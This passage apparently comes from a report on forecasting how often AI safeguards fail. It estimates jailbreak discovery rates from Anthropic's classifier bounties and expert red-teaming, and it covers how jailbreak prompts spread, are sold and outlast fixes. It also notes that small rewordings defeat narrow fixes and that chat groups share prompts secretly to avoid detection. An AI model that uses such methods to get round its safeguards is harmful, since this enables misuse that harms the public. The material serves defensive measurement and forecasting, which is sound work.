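Deciding what to count as a find and whose effort to include is harder than dividing finds by effort. The rate is also usually very uncertain because there are so few finds.

### Two programmes, several rates

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two programmes that tested classifiers, smaller AI models that screen the main model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic had trained these classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a two-month bounty on a prototype, participants looked for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that would make Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions in detail. The top reward was $15,000. Anthropic counted 183 participants as active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times.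 Together they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and nobody found a universal jailbreak.

The estimated discovery rate is zero, but by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as 3 universal jailbreaks per 3,000 hours, or one per 1,000 hours. Whether that is low depends on how many hours people spend searching after release. If they spend 50,000 hours, that rate would produce 50 universal jailbreaks.

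The other programme was a week-long public challenge in February 2025 with eight questions. It tested a later system that refused fewer harmless requests. Anthropic reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Four teams got detailed answers to all eight questions and shared $55,000. One team had a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic judged another team's method to be borderline universal. HackerOne, the bounty company that worked with Anthropic on the challenge, reports in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that the other two teams used several separate jailbreaks.

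The number of finds is therefore one, two or four, depending on the definition. The number of hours is also open to choice, because the 339 participants were only those who had passed at least one question. Altogether, 13,960 people tried the system, for an estimated 10,000 hours or more. These are the resulting rates per 1,000 hours:

| What counts as a find | Hours of the 339 | Hours of all 13,960 |
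|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreak (1) | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Universal or borderline (2) | 0.54 | 0.20 |
| All eight questions answered (4) | 1.08 | 0.40 |

The highest rate is about eleven times the lowest. Each rate can be useful if the forecaster multiplies it by the matching kind of effort. The rates in the right-hand column apply to all the hours that curious people will spend, and those in the middle column apply to hours spent by people with some skill. The middle-column rates are probably a little too high even for that group, because they leave out the hours of capable people who never got past the first question.

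At a rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, a 3,000-hour search would find none 44% of the time. The prototype may therefore have been no stronger than the later system, even though participants found a universal jailbreak only in the later one. The prototype's participants also had to get answers to ten questions instead of eight.

These rates assume that finds come at a steady pace, but the challenge casts doubt on this. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, and then four teams did so in the last two. If the rate had been constant and the hours spread evenly over the week, the chance of all four falling in the last two days would have been (2/7)⁴, or 0.7%. Participants may have improved with practice, but the delay could also reflect the time it takes to work through eight levels, or the fact that Anthropic announced the cash prizes only on the third day. If the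 contest had closed after five days, it would have recorded zero finds.

### Twenty-one findings on four systems

A larger comparison comes from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They ran bounties on four of Anthropic's classifier systems:

- The oldest system screened inputs and outputs separately.
- The combined system used one classifier that read the input and output together.
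- The two-stage system sent every exchange through a cheap classifier, which passed suspicious ones to a better classifier.
- The newest system replaced the cheap classifier with a probe, a simple detector that reads the main model's internal activity.

A finding counted as high-risk if the method got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer scoring at least half as high for detail as one from a model without safeguards.

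The standard way to put error margins on such counts is the Poisson distribution. If finds occur independently at a constant rate of λ per query, the chance of exactly k finds in E queries is

P(k) = e^(−λE) · (λE)^k / k!

The exact 95% interval starts at the rate for which k or more finds would have a 2.5% chance. It ends at the rate for which k or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. For a count of one, the limits are 0.025 and 5.57 expected finds, and for a count of 13 they are 6.9 and 22.2. Dividing the limits by the number of queries gives:

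| System | High-risk findings | Queries | Findings per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Combined | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Newest | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

All four intervals overlap, and a rate of 15 per million would fit any of the systems. But two rates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, so it is better to test the difference directly. The oldest and newest systems had 14 findings between them, and the newest received 22.2% of their combined queries. If the two were equally weak, each finding would have had a 22.2% chance of falling on the newest system. The chance that at most one of the 14 did so is

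0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 3% + 12% = 15%

A gap this large in favour of the newest system would arise by chance about 15% of the time. Counting equally unlikely results in the other direction raises this to about 33%. The best estimate is that the newest system yields findings 3.7 times less often, with a 95% interval from about 160 times less often to 1.8 times more often.

Cunningham and colleagues call the newest system the most robust of the four. It may well be, but one finding in 198,000 queries is weak evidence. If they had tested it with 695,000 queries and recorded four findings, a gap like this would have arisen by chance only about 2.5% of the time. There is somewhat better evidence for reading input and output together, a change the three later systems share. Those three had eight findings in 993,000 queries. If they were as weak as the oldest system, so few findings would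 have turned up about 4.5% of the time. I think grouping these systems is reasonable only because they share this design; a forecaster who tried many groupings could expect some to look significant by luck.

Even these intervals are too narrow, because the Poisson formula treats each find as an independent event. In a bounty, someone who discovers a promising approach may submit several methods based on it, and a skilled participant is likely to succeed more than once. If four people produced the 13 findings on the oldest system, the data would contain only about four independent events, and the interval would widen from 10–32 per million queries to roughly 5–48. A forecaster with the full records can check this by repeatedly resampling participants, keeping each person's queries and finds together, and seeing how much the rate varies. With only one or two successful participants, this check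 will still understate the uncertainty.

The bounties also differed in ways that affect the count. The oldest system guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the newest guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. The top reward rose from the $25,000 Anthropic offered for the oldest system to $35,000 for the two-stage and newest systems. For those two, Cunningham and colleagues also replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants test questions with grading criteria, and paid less for methods that answered fewer questions. The test questions and criteria should make finds more frequent, but the lower payments gave a participant whose method answered six questions, enough for a high-risk finding, less reason to submit it.

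Time to discovery can also mislead. The only finding on the newest system took 30 hours by the finder's own estimate, while the whole programme took about 1,736 hours. A forecaster who wants to predict finds from total effort needs the larger number, because the 30 hours leave out everyone who failed. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the quickest find on the newest system took longer than the quickest on any other. That would tend to happen even if the systems were equally strong, because the quickest of 13 finds will usually be quicker than a single find.

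### People who do not enter bounties

No participant in the bounty on the two-stage system found a method that answered all eight questions at the required level of detail. Experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for it, although Cunningham and colleagues say that they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A forecaster who applied the bounty's zero success rate to all attackers would therefore have been wrong.

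Bounties attract people who are willing to register, follow the rules and disclose their methods. They miss specialists who can earn more elsewhere and most people who want to use a jailbreak for harm. Some people who find a working method keep it to themselves or sell it. Large organisations also find jailbreaks during their own work. In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reportedly because Amazon had found a jailbreak, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

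The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, states in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. The report compares two systems released six months apart, both attacked with requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier system in 10 minutes using a publicly known method, but took more than seven hours to break the later one because that required developing a new method. Only the later time measures how long it took to discover a jailbreak, so the fortyfold difference does not compare the same kind of work.

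The time experts need also depends on the subject. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The Decoder reported that in 2026 the institute's researchers needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version.

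One find in seven hours is about 140 per 1,000 hours, roughly 500 times the rate of universal jailbreaks among the 339 participants in Anthropic's challenge. This ratio is only a rough guide because the systems and standards differ, but it shows why an hour of search is a poor unit unless the forecaster also specifies who is searching. The institute expects a novice to take far longer than its experts.

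Other differences made Anthropic's challenge easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate suspicious accounts and update its safeguards. A bounty rate can be too low because the best attackers are absent, or too high because the conditions are easier. These errors may not cancel out, so adjusting for each one separately is safer.

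### Whether finding and fixing protects

A developer who runs a bounty hopes to fix each weakness before an attacker finds it. Whether this works depends on rediscovery, the chance that two people searching separately find the same weakness.

*Why Information Security Is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) gives an example in which a defender tests far more than an attacker but probably still misses the bug the attacker finds. Suppose a large program has a million bugs, and each would take a billion hours of testing to find on average. Testing then finds one bug per 1,000 hours on average, so an attacker who works 1,000 hours in a year can expect to find one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours, 10,000 times as long, finds about 10,000 bugs. That is only 1% of the total, so there is a 99% chance that the attacker's bug is not among them.

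The result depends on every bug being equally hard to find. Suppose instead that a model has ten easy jailbreaks, each taking 1,000 hours to find on average, and 1,000 hard ones, each taking a million hours. An attacker with 100 hours would expect to find 1.1 jailbreaks, 1 easy and 0.1 hard. A bounty with 10,000 hours of searching would almost certainly find all ten easy jailbreaks and about ten hard ones. Once the developer has fixed these, the attacker's expected number of finds falls elevenfold, to 0.1. Another 10,000 hours would turn up about ten more hard jailbreaks, but fixing them would reduce the attacker's expected number by only about 1%.

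The first bounty on a new system can therefore add far more protection than the second, and the number of jailbreaks found is a poor measure of that protection. In the example, the second bounty finds half as many jailbreaks as the first but adds almost no protection.

Evidence from software bounties suggests that easy finds run out. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne. They found that a researcher's chance of finding another bug in the same programme fell quickly with each find, too quickly for higher rewards to make up for it. Researchers therefore had a strong incentive to move to newly launched programmes, where easy bugs remained. A fall in reports may mean that the product has become safer, that researchers have left, or both, and telling these explanations apart requires a record of how much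 effort researchers put into searching.

Measured rediscovery rates vary widely. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied more than 200 exploits for flaws unknown to the software's developers. It estimated that outsiders discovered about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile within a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 4,300 flaws in products such as web browsers and the Android operating system. It estimated that 15% to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year.

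The samples probably account for much of the difference. The exploits in the stockpile were valuable to people who kept them secret, and a rediscovery counted only if it became public. The flaws in browsers and Android had been reported to developers, often in products where many researchers were seeking the same rewards.

Suppose an attacker holds one secret jailbreak and the developer promptly fixes everything that others report. The attacker would have a 5.7% chance of losing the jailbreak within a year at the lower rediscovery rate, and a 20% chance at the higher one. The higher rate seems more suitable for jailbreaks that hobbyists can find in a weekend, and the lower one for those that need specialists and automated tools. But neither study measured jailbreaks, and a fix to a language model can do more than a fix to one line of code, since retraining a classifier on one jailbreak may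 also block similar ones. The rediscovery rate then depends on how broadly the forecaster defines a method, because two reported prompts with different wording may exploit the same weakness.

### Estimating what remains unfound

Repeated finds also contain information about methods that nobody has found yet. If participants keep reporting the same few methods, there are probably few others within their reach. If almost every report is new, there are probably many. Good–Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, turns this idea into a number:

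chance that the next find is new ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of finds, including repeats, and f₁ is the number of methods found exactly once. If we remove one find at random, its method is missing from the remaining finds only if that method was found only once, which is true for a share f₁/n of the finds. The estimate treats the next find like the removed one, so the chance that it uses a new method is about f₁/n.

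Suppose participants in a bounty make 40 finds using 22 different methods. Fourteen methods appear once, five appear twice, and three account for the other 16 finds. The chance that the next find uses a new method is then about 14/40, or 35%. A related formula from ecology, f₁²/(2f₂), gives a rough minimum for the number of methods still unfound, where f₁ is the number of methods found exactly once and f₂ the number found exactly twice. Here it gives 14²/(2 × 5), or about 20.

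The estimate is useful only when some failures are found more than once. The newest of Anthropic's four systems had a single high-risk finding, so f₁/n is 1/1, or 100%, which gives a forecaster almost no information. With no findings, f₁/n is undefined, and the forecaster has to go back to an upper bound on the discovery rate.

Good–Turing estimation assumes that the chance of finding each method stays the same, so it also suffers from the adaptive sampling bias that *STADS* describes. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for purely random testing greatly underestimate the remaining risk when a fuzzer learns from its earlier inputs. An engineer who relied on these estimators to decide when to stop might need to test for orders of magnitude longer than they indicate.

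People in a bounty learn in a similar way. A method that was too hard in the first week may become easy once someone understands how the safeguards respond, so an estimate based on early repeats will be too low for later weeks. Counting participants who work separately partly corrects for this, as does counting whole sessions instead of queries. In the example, suppose each of the 40 finds is one participant's discovery of one method. Dividing the 14 methods that only one participant found by the 200 participants gives an estimate of 0.07 new methods, on average, from one more participant. This estimate applies to a new participant with the same skills and the same amount of time, not to what the original 200 would find in another month.

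The rules of the bounty can distort the estimate too. Many bounties pay only the first person to report a flaw, so participants who suspect someone else has already reported it may not report it themselves. The missing repeats make f₁/n too high. If participants share methods in a chat group, they produce more repeats that aren't independent, and these make f₁/n too low. A developer who uses the estimate should therefore record duplicates, pay at least a little for them, and ask participants where they got their ideas.

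### Rewards, participation and automated search in 2026

A reward affects who searches and for how long. Anthropic's public challenge paid $55,000 for about 3,700 hours of work by 339 participants, or about $15 an hour, and most of them received nothing. Many specialists could earn far more doing other work. A $15,000 prize may therefore go unclaimed because the people who could find a jailbreak have better uses for their time, so an unclaimed prize does not show that a jailbreak would cost $15,000 to find.

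In November 2026, OpenAI raised its largest possible bug bounty payout to $172,000 and, on average, more than quadrupled the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). These rewards are for security flaws in OpenAI's software, but they may draw skilled people away from jailbreak contests that pay less.

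Suppose a bounty produces five finds in 1,000 hours of work. The developer then quadruples the reward, which attracts 4,000 hours of work and produces 12 finds. Finds per month have more than doubled, but finds per 1,000 hours have fallen from five to three, perhaps because the newcomers are less skilled or the easy methods are gone. Both changes could happen even if the model is as weak as before. Anyone comparing counts from before and after a change in rewards also needs to know the hours worked.

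Higher prizes do not guarantee more participants. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, launched one in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said that fewer people were both able and willing to test leading models than before (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Contests now focus on AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools, and attacking them takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. If less skilled participants leave, the discovery rate per hour could rise even if the models have not become weaker.

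Human hours are also becoming harder to interpret because AI does more of the searching. An hour spent supervising an automated search may produce far more attempts than an hour spent writing prompts by hand. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of GPU (AI processor) time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. A discovery rate per human hour would leave out nearly all of this effort.

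AI also makes it easy to write reports, whether or not they describe a real flaw. In July 2026, the software platform GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private programme after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Raw report counts are therefore a poor numerator for the rate of finding failures. If reviewers fall behind, even the count of confirmed finds may reflect how fast they work. A private programme is easier to manage, but its results describe a selected group of participants.

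Confirmed finds also differ in importance. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It is based on how much a method adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, and how easily people can obtain it and turn it into an attack. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below, so ten minor finds may matter less than one severe one. People can also disagree about whether something is a find. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that shortly after Fable 5 launched, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak.

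A bounty is most useful to a forecaster when the developer defines in advance what counts as a find and records human hours, computing time and money for each participant. The forecaster can then calculate the rate of finds per unit of effort separately for people working by hand and for automated search, and multiply each rate by the effort expected from that group after release. If the forecaster pooled the two groups, a change in the mix of participants could be mistaken for a change in the model.

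## Allowing for jailbreaks that are shared and sold

A discovery rate counts new working methods, but the number of failures depends on how many people use each method and how often. A simple model multiplies three terms:

failures per month = discoveries per month × people who obtain each method × successful uses per person before it is fixed

Suppose users who search for jailbreaks find one every two months, and each finder uses it 50 times without sharing it. The model then fails 0.5 × 1 × 50 = 25 times a month. If each jailbreak instead reaches 2,000 people who use it 10 times each, the model fails 0.5 × 2,000 × 10 = 10,000 times a month. That is 400 times as many failures, even though the model is equally hard to jailbreak in both cases.

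These figures are long-run averages. If discoveries arrive at random at this rate, no new method will be found in about 61% of months, so with a forecast of 10,000 a month we should expect quiet periods and occasional bursts of 20,000.

### What a faster fix does

Fixing a jailbreak faster gives each person less time to use it. If the jailbreak is still spreading, a faster fix also means fewer people get it while it works.

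To see how much this matters, suppose the developer takes 50 days to fix each method. The finder who keeps it private uses it once a day. The shared method reaches 40 new people a day, and each of them uses it successfully 0.4 times a day. By day 50 it has reached 2,000 people, who have had it for 25 days on average and used it 10 times each, as in the example above. Earlier fixes would give these results:

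| Time to fix | Failures per month, method kept private | Failures per month, method shared |
|---|---|---|
| 50 days | 25 | 10,000 |
| 25 days | 12.5 | 2,500 |
| 10 days | 5 | 400 |

Halving the time to a fix halves the failures from the private method and cuts those from the shared method to a quarter. The shared method's failures fall further because half as many people get it before the fix, and they have it for half as long.

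Speed matters even more if each new user passes the method on. If one person has the method at first and the number of people who have it doubles every five days, 32 people have it on day 25 and more than 2,000 on day 55.

Developers may take longer to notice a private method because it appears less often in their logs. But even if the finder used it daily for 300 days, it would cause 150 failures a month, fewer than the shared method causes if developers fix it in ten days.

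### How far methods spread

The most detailed measurements of how jailbreaks spread come from the first year after ChatGPT's release. For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had posted on forums, chat servers and prompt-sharing websites between December 2022 and December 2023. Of the 803 accounts that posted them, 79% shared a jailbreak only once, while 28 kept refining and posting prompts for more than 100 days.

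Shen and colleagues grouped prompts with similar wording into 131 families. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts each. On average, two accounts shared each of these small families over 42 days, while 24 accounts shared each larger one over 208 days.

Because reach and lifetime are linked, multiplying their averages gives the wrong result. Multiplying accounts by days gives 84 account-days for a typical small family and 4,992 for a typical larger one. On these figures, the larger families make up less than a tenth of all families but about 85% of the account-days. A forecaster who multiplied the average number of accounts by the average number of days would get less than half the correct average. It is better to estimate failures for each method separately and add them up.

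This study covers only accounts that posted prompts, and many more people probably read them. One jailbreak forum had about 13,500 members, of whom 183, or one in 74, had posted prompts in the data. Not all members try what they read, so the number of people who obtain a method is between 183 and 13,500.

Usage counts give a more direct estimate. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) studied malicious services built on language models, along with free chatbots that people had set up on public platforms for similar purposes. On one platform that published usage figures, 73 malicious chatbots averaged about 10,600 uses each, compared with about 3,800 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary ones. The 20,000 uses per discovery in the invented example are therefore plausible. However, the platform counted every use, including harmless requests and refusals, so there must have been fewer successful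 harmful uses.

### How long methods keep working

A prompt can circulate long after it stops working, so the 208 days are a poor measure of its useful life. Shen and colleagues also tested prompts against three versions of GPT-3.5, which gives better evidence. These are the average success rates, with that of the best prompt in brackets:

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Prompts from the 11 largest families | Prompts from smaller families |
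|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 68.5% (99.8%) | 64.4% (100%) |
| June 2023 | 67.1% (99.7%) | 61.4% (100%) |
| November 2023 | 10.3% (47.7%) | 16.2% (86.7%) |

The June update barely affected the jailbreaks, while the November update stopped most of them. Some less popular prompts survived it, including three that still worked more than 80% of the time. This could be because OpenAI had concentrated on the best-known prompts. If so, a method that few people know keeps working for longer, which partly makes up for having fewer users.

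The November fix was also narrow. The model refused even simple arithmetic when it came with one of the blocked prompts, which suggests that the safeguard recognised the prompts themselves. With small changes to the wording, the average success rate for the largest families rose from 10.3% to as much as 38.8%, and the best prompt's rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. On average, it took fewer than ten altered versions to beat the original's success rate. The forecast therefore counts a method as fixed only when its easy variants fail too. Otherwise it will stop counting failures too soon, because users who copy the method can still make it work by trying a few variants.

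Developers can shorten a method's life by updating their safeguards more often. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested this in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using data from 2023. When they trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. In another comparison, retraining the detector every week on its own labels cut the share it missed from 4% to 0.3%, while it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless queries. If copying users made the same number of attempts, about one thirteenth as many attempts would get past the detector.

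Weekly retraining would probably work less well in practice than this result suggests. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to defeat it. They also simulated the spread of many of the jailbreaks by sampling them in proportion to users' votes on a website. Retraining worked because jailbreaks changed gradually, and the researchers warn that it can fail against completely new ones. A separate monitor, which checked whether a suspected jailbreak made a model answer known harmful questions, caught some of the new attacks that the retrained detector missed.

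Services can also disappear for reasons unrelated to safeguards. Of nine malicious services that Lin and colleagues obtained in 2023, four still worked in March 2024. Three had stopped because OpenAI retired the models they relied on, and two because their websites shut down.

These lifetimes all come from 2023 and early 2024, before developers introduced the classifiers described in the previous section. They are good evidence that a few methods can account for most failures, but a poor basis for numerical estimates about a model released in 2026.

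### What the finder does with the method

A finder can report a method to the developer, keep it private, share it within a small group, publish it or sell it. This choice can affect the number of failures more than the discovery rate does. Suppose searching users find ten methods. They report seven after using each five times, keep two private and use each 50 times, and publish one that people use 20,000 times. The ten methods cause 20,135 failures, more than 99% of them from the published one. Finding and reporting seven more methods after five uses each would add only 35 failures, but publishing another method that people used as often as the first would add 20,000.

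A forecaster should therefore estimate both how many jailbreaks people discover and how many become public. Bounties can reduce the number that become public by paying finders to report privately, provided the developer fixes the method before someone else finds and publishes it.

Some groups limit how far a method spreads. Shen and colleagues found chat-server users who asked each other not to post prompts publicly, to avoid detection. One secretly shared family of prompts took 109 days to get from a chat server to the prompt-sharing websites and 142 days to reach a public forum. On average, prompts appeared on the websites only 23 days after first appearing on a forum or chat server. A developer who watches public sites would have learned of the secretly shared family months late. Its small audience would have kept the number of failures low at first, but the method could still have been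 working when a larger audience found it.

Selling a method also limits its spread, at least at first, because a seller loses business when buyers can get it free. Lin and colleagues traced 84 payments to one malicious service over about two months in 2023. If each payment came from one person, the service had at most 84 paying customers in that time. The free chatbots were each used thousands of times. But a buyer can publish or resell a method, so the seller's customer count is only a starting point for estimating how many people will obtain it.

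### Methods, stolen access and unrestricted models

People who pay for harmful AI output may be buying any of three things, and only a working method is evidence of weakness in the model that the forecast covers:

| What the buyer gets | What the supply depends on | Effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A method for defeating the model's safeguards | How hard the safeguards are to defeat | Direct evidence of a weakness, if the method works |
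| Stolen or resold access to the model | How well customers and developers protect accounts | Cheaper attempts, with the same chance of success per query |
| A different model without safeguards | Which models people can download and modify | No failures of the forecast model, and perhaps less demand for jailbreaks |

Advertisements often don't make these differences clear. Of the nine services Lin and colleagues obtained, three used jailbreak prompts, five used models the researchers classed as uncensored, and one used an ordinary model with safeguards. Treating all nine as jailbreaks would triple the count. Even the three that used jailbreak prompts might not have worked on the model a forecaster cares about.

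Models without safeguards have become very easy to obtain. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) used the documented links between models and their training data to identify 11,598 uncensored models on one hosting platform. They checked a random sample of 84, and all were uncensored. People had downloaded 25 of the models more than a million times each, but downloads are a poor measure of misuse. The most downloaded, at over 19 million, was a general-purpose model that had never had any moderation. On underground forums, experienced users also helped newcomers build cheap alternatives to paid malicious services.

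Stolen access can come from credentials that website owners accidentally expose to the public. *Keys on Doormats* (2026) tracked such credentials, including keys for cloud and AI services, and reports that they stayed public for 12 months on average. Only 10% disappeared in the first month. OpenAI's keys were exposed for less time, partly because its service was too new for longer exposures. A thief with such a key can send queries at someone else's expense, however strong the model's safeguards are.

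A court case shows how sellers can combine stolen access with a way around the safeguards. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that a group used stolen customer credentials and custom software to generate thousands of harmful images with the company's AI service. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the group into creators, who built the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them; and users. Providers often offered several levels of service at different prices.

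The complaint describes seven users. Four allegedly made harmful images, while the other three gained unlawful access but did not appear to produce anything that broke Microsoft's content rules. Counting every user of stolen access as a source of failures would therefore overstate the total. An email to Microsoft's lawyers mentioned a related service with more than 3,500 users, but this tip is unverified, so it is weak evidence of how many people obtain a method.

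More recent evidence suggests that cheap access has become a larger part of the problem. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. It attributed the falling cost of attacks largely to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers do not need a new jailbreak to use open models or resellers, so the rise in attacks does not show that models have become easier to jailbreak.

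*Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted 513 open-source projects that repackage free access to AI services for use by other programs. Of these, 93% were created in 2026, though some of this apparent growth may be due to older projects disappearing before the count. The ten most popular projects received 89% of all the stars, which users give to projects they like.

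Cheaper access mainly affects a forecast by increasing the number of attempts. The novice described by Clymer and colleagues had to spend part of a limited budget on replacing banned accounts. If replacement accounts become cheaper, the same novice can search for longer and use a working method more often, even though each query is no more likely to succeed.

Resold access also complicates measurement, because the buyer may not get the advertised model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested 24 model offerings from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. Scores for harmful output ranged from well below those of the official model to nearly twice as high. Before counting a jailbreak demonstrated through a reseller, a forecaster should repeat it through the developer's own service.

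### What prices show

It is tempting to treat the price of a jailbreak as the cost of finding one. Under ideal conditions, a price does give two limits on that cost. If a seller searches for a method in order to make money and expects n buyers to pay a price v each, then

seller's expected search cost ≤ n × v

because a costlier search would lose money. A buyer, meanwhile, would not pay more than the cost of finding a method without the seller's help:

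v ≤ buyer's expected search cost

Suppose a method sells for $100 and the seller expects 300 buyers. The seller could afford to spend up to $30,000 searching for it, and each buyer would expect to spend at least $100 finding it themselves. If the seller and buyers were equally skilled, the cost of finding the method would be between $100 and $30,000, so the price alone gives only a lower bound.

Even these limits hold only if the method works, buyers have good reason to believe it does, and the price covers nothing else. The upper limit also requires a seller who is searching for profit and estimates demand correctly. In practice, at least one of these conditions often fails.

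Fraud is an obvious problem. Lin and colleagues paid for three of the malicious services in their 2023 study and never received access. One charged $199 a month, the highest price in the study. Another had 84 traced payments totaling $28,325. Buyers clearly wanted what it advertised, but its revenue is not evidence that anyone had found a working jailbreak.

Some sellers also search for reasons other than money, so they may charge far less than their search time was worth. Two of the three services that relied on jailbreak prompts charged ten forum tokens each, and the accounts that Shen and colleagues studied posted prompts that anyone could copy. If a hobbyist spends 200 hours on a method and gives it away, its price is zero, but the next person to search may still need 200 hours.

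Bundling can push the price in the other direction. The third service charged $90 a month for a ready-made chatbot, which covered convenience and access to a model as well as the jailbreak. In the case Microsoft describes, the package included stolen access, software and instructions. Nobody could work out the price of the safeguard bypass from the total without knowing what the other parts would cost separately.

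A cheap substitute also limits what buyers will pay. In 2023, one service sold 50 messages to an uncensored model for $0.78. If that model could do a buyer's task, the buyer had little reason to pay hundreds of dollars for a jailbreak of a stronger model, even if the jailbreak had cost thousands to find. Prices are therefore more informative for tasks that only the best protected models can do.

Discounts on access are even harder to interpret, because a low price may mean that the buyer is getting a weaker model. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 services that resell access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Of the ten that charged less than the official price, seven gave answers that differed measurably in accuracy from the official model's, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. A gap at least this large would arise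 by chance about 7% of the time, so the link with price is plausible but unproven.

Wu and colleagues also found five resellers that reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for the same requests. Account records confirmed that one of them charged customers for the extra tokens. Such charges can make a reseller more expensive than the official service even when it advertises a discount. For example, if a reseller charges half the official rate but adds 4,200 tokens to a 1,000-token request, the buyer pays for 5,200 tokens at half price, which is 2.6 times the official cost.

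Changes in price are ambiguous too. A buyer who uses a method once a day, and values each use at $20, would pay up to $1,000 if they expect it to last 50 days, but only up to $200 if the developer usually fixes methods within ten. Faster fixes would therefore lower the price even if methods were just as hard to find. The price may also fall because buyers have begun to share the method for free, in which case failures could be most numerous when the price is lowest.

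A developer can learn more by obtaining the product and testing it, with legal and ethical approval, as Lin and colleagues had for their purchases. The tests show whether the method works on the current model, how many kinds of request it covers and whether the latest fix stops it. The developer can then estimate successful uses per person from the measured success rate, and estimate how many people have the method by searching public sites for copies.

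## Combining ordinary and searching users in one forecast

A forecaster who has one failure rate for ordinary users and another for searching and copying users can combine them in a weighted average:

r = (1 − ε) · r₁ + ε · r₂

Here r₁ is the number of failures per query among ordinary users, r₂ is the number per query among searching and copying users, and ε is the share of all queries that the second group sends. The forecast for a month is the overall rate r times the number of queries that month. Even a tiny ε can matter, because r₂ may be millions of times as large as r₁.

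The formula works only if ε and r₂ count the same queries. An attacker may send nine harmless messages before one real attempt that succeeds 30% of the time. In that case, r₂ is 3% if ε includes all ten messages and 30% if ε includes only the attempt. Both choices give the same forecast, but combining an ε that includes all ten messages with an r₂ of 30% would make the attackers' contribution to the forecast ten times too high.

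A forecast can also count attacks twice, because a rate from replayed conversations, such as those Williams and colleagues used, already includes last month's attacks. To get r₁, the developer has to remove every session it can recognise as coming from a searching or copying user. Otherwise the replayed rate is closer to r than to r₁.

### How many queries come from people looking for failures

In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 people in the UK who used chatbots at least once a week. Surprisingly many, about 28% of those who answered the question, had tried to get a chatbot to produce something it had refused. They cited entertainment, curiosity about the chatbot's limits and a wish for specific information about equally often. One respondent was writing a book and wanted a gory scene, and another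 thought the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request.

The 28% figure is a share of users who had ever tried, while ε is a share of queries. If 28% of users each made three such attempts a year, and the average user sent 1,000 queries a year, ε would be 0.28 × 3/1,000, or about one in 1,200. Many of those attempts would also be unrelated to the failure in the forecast.

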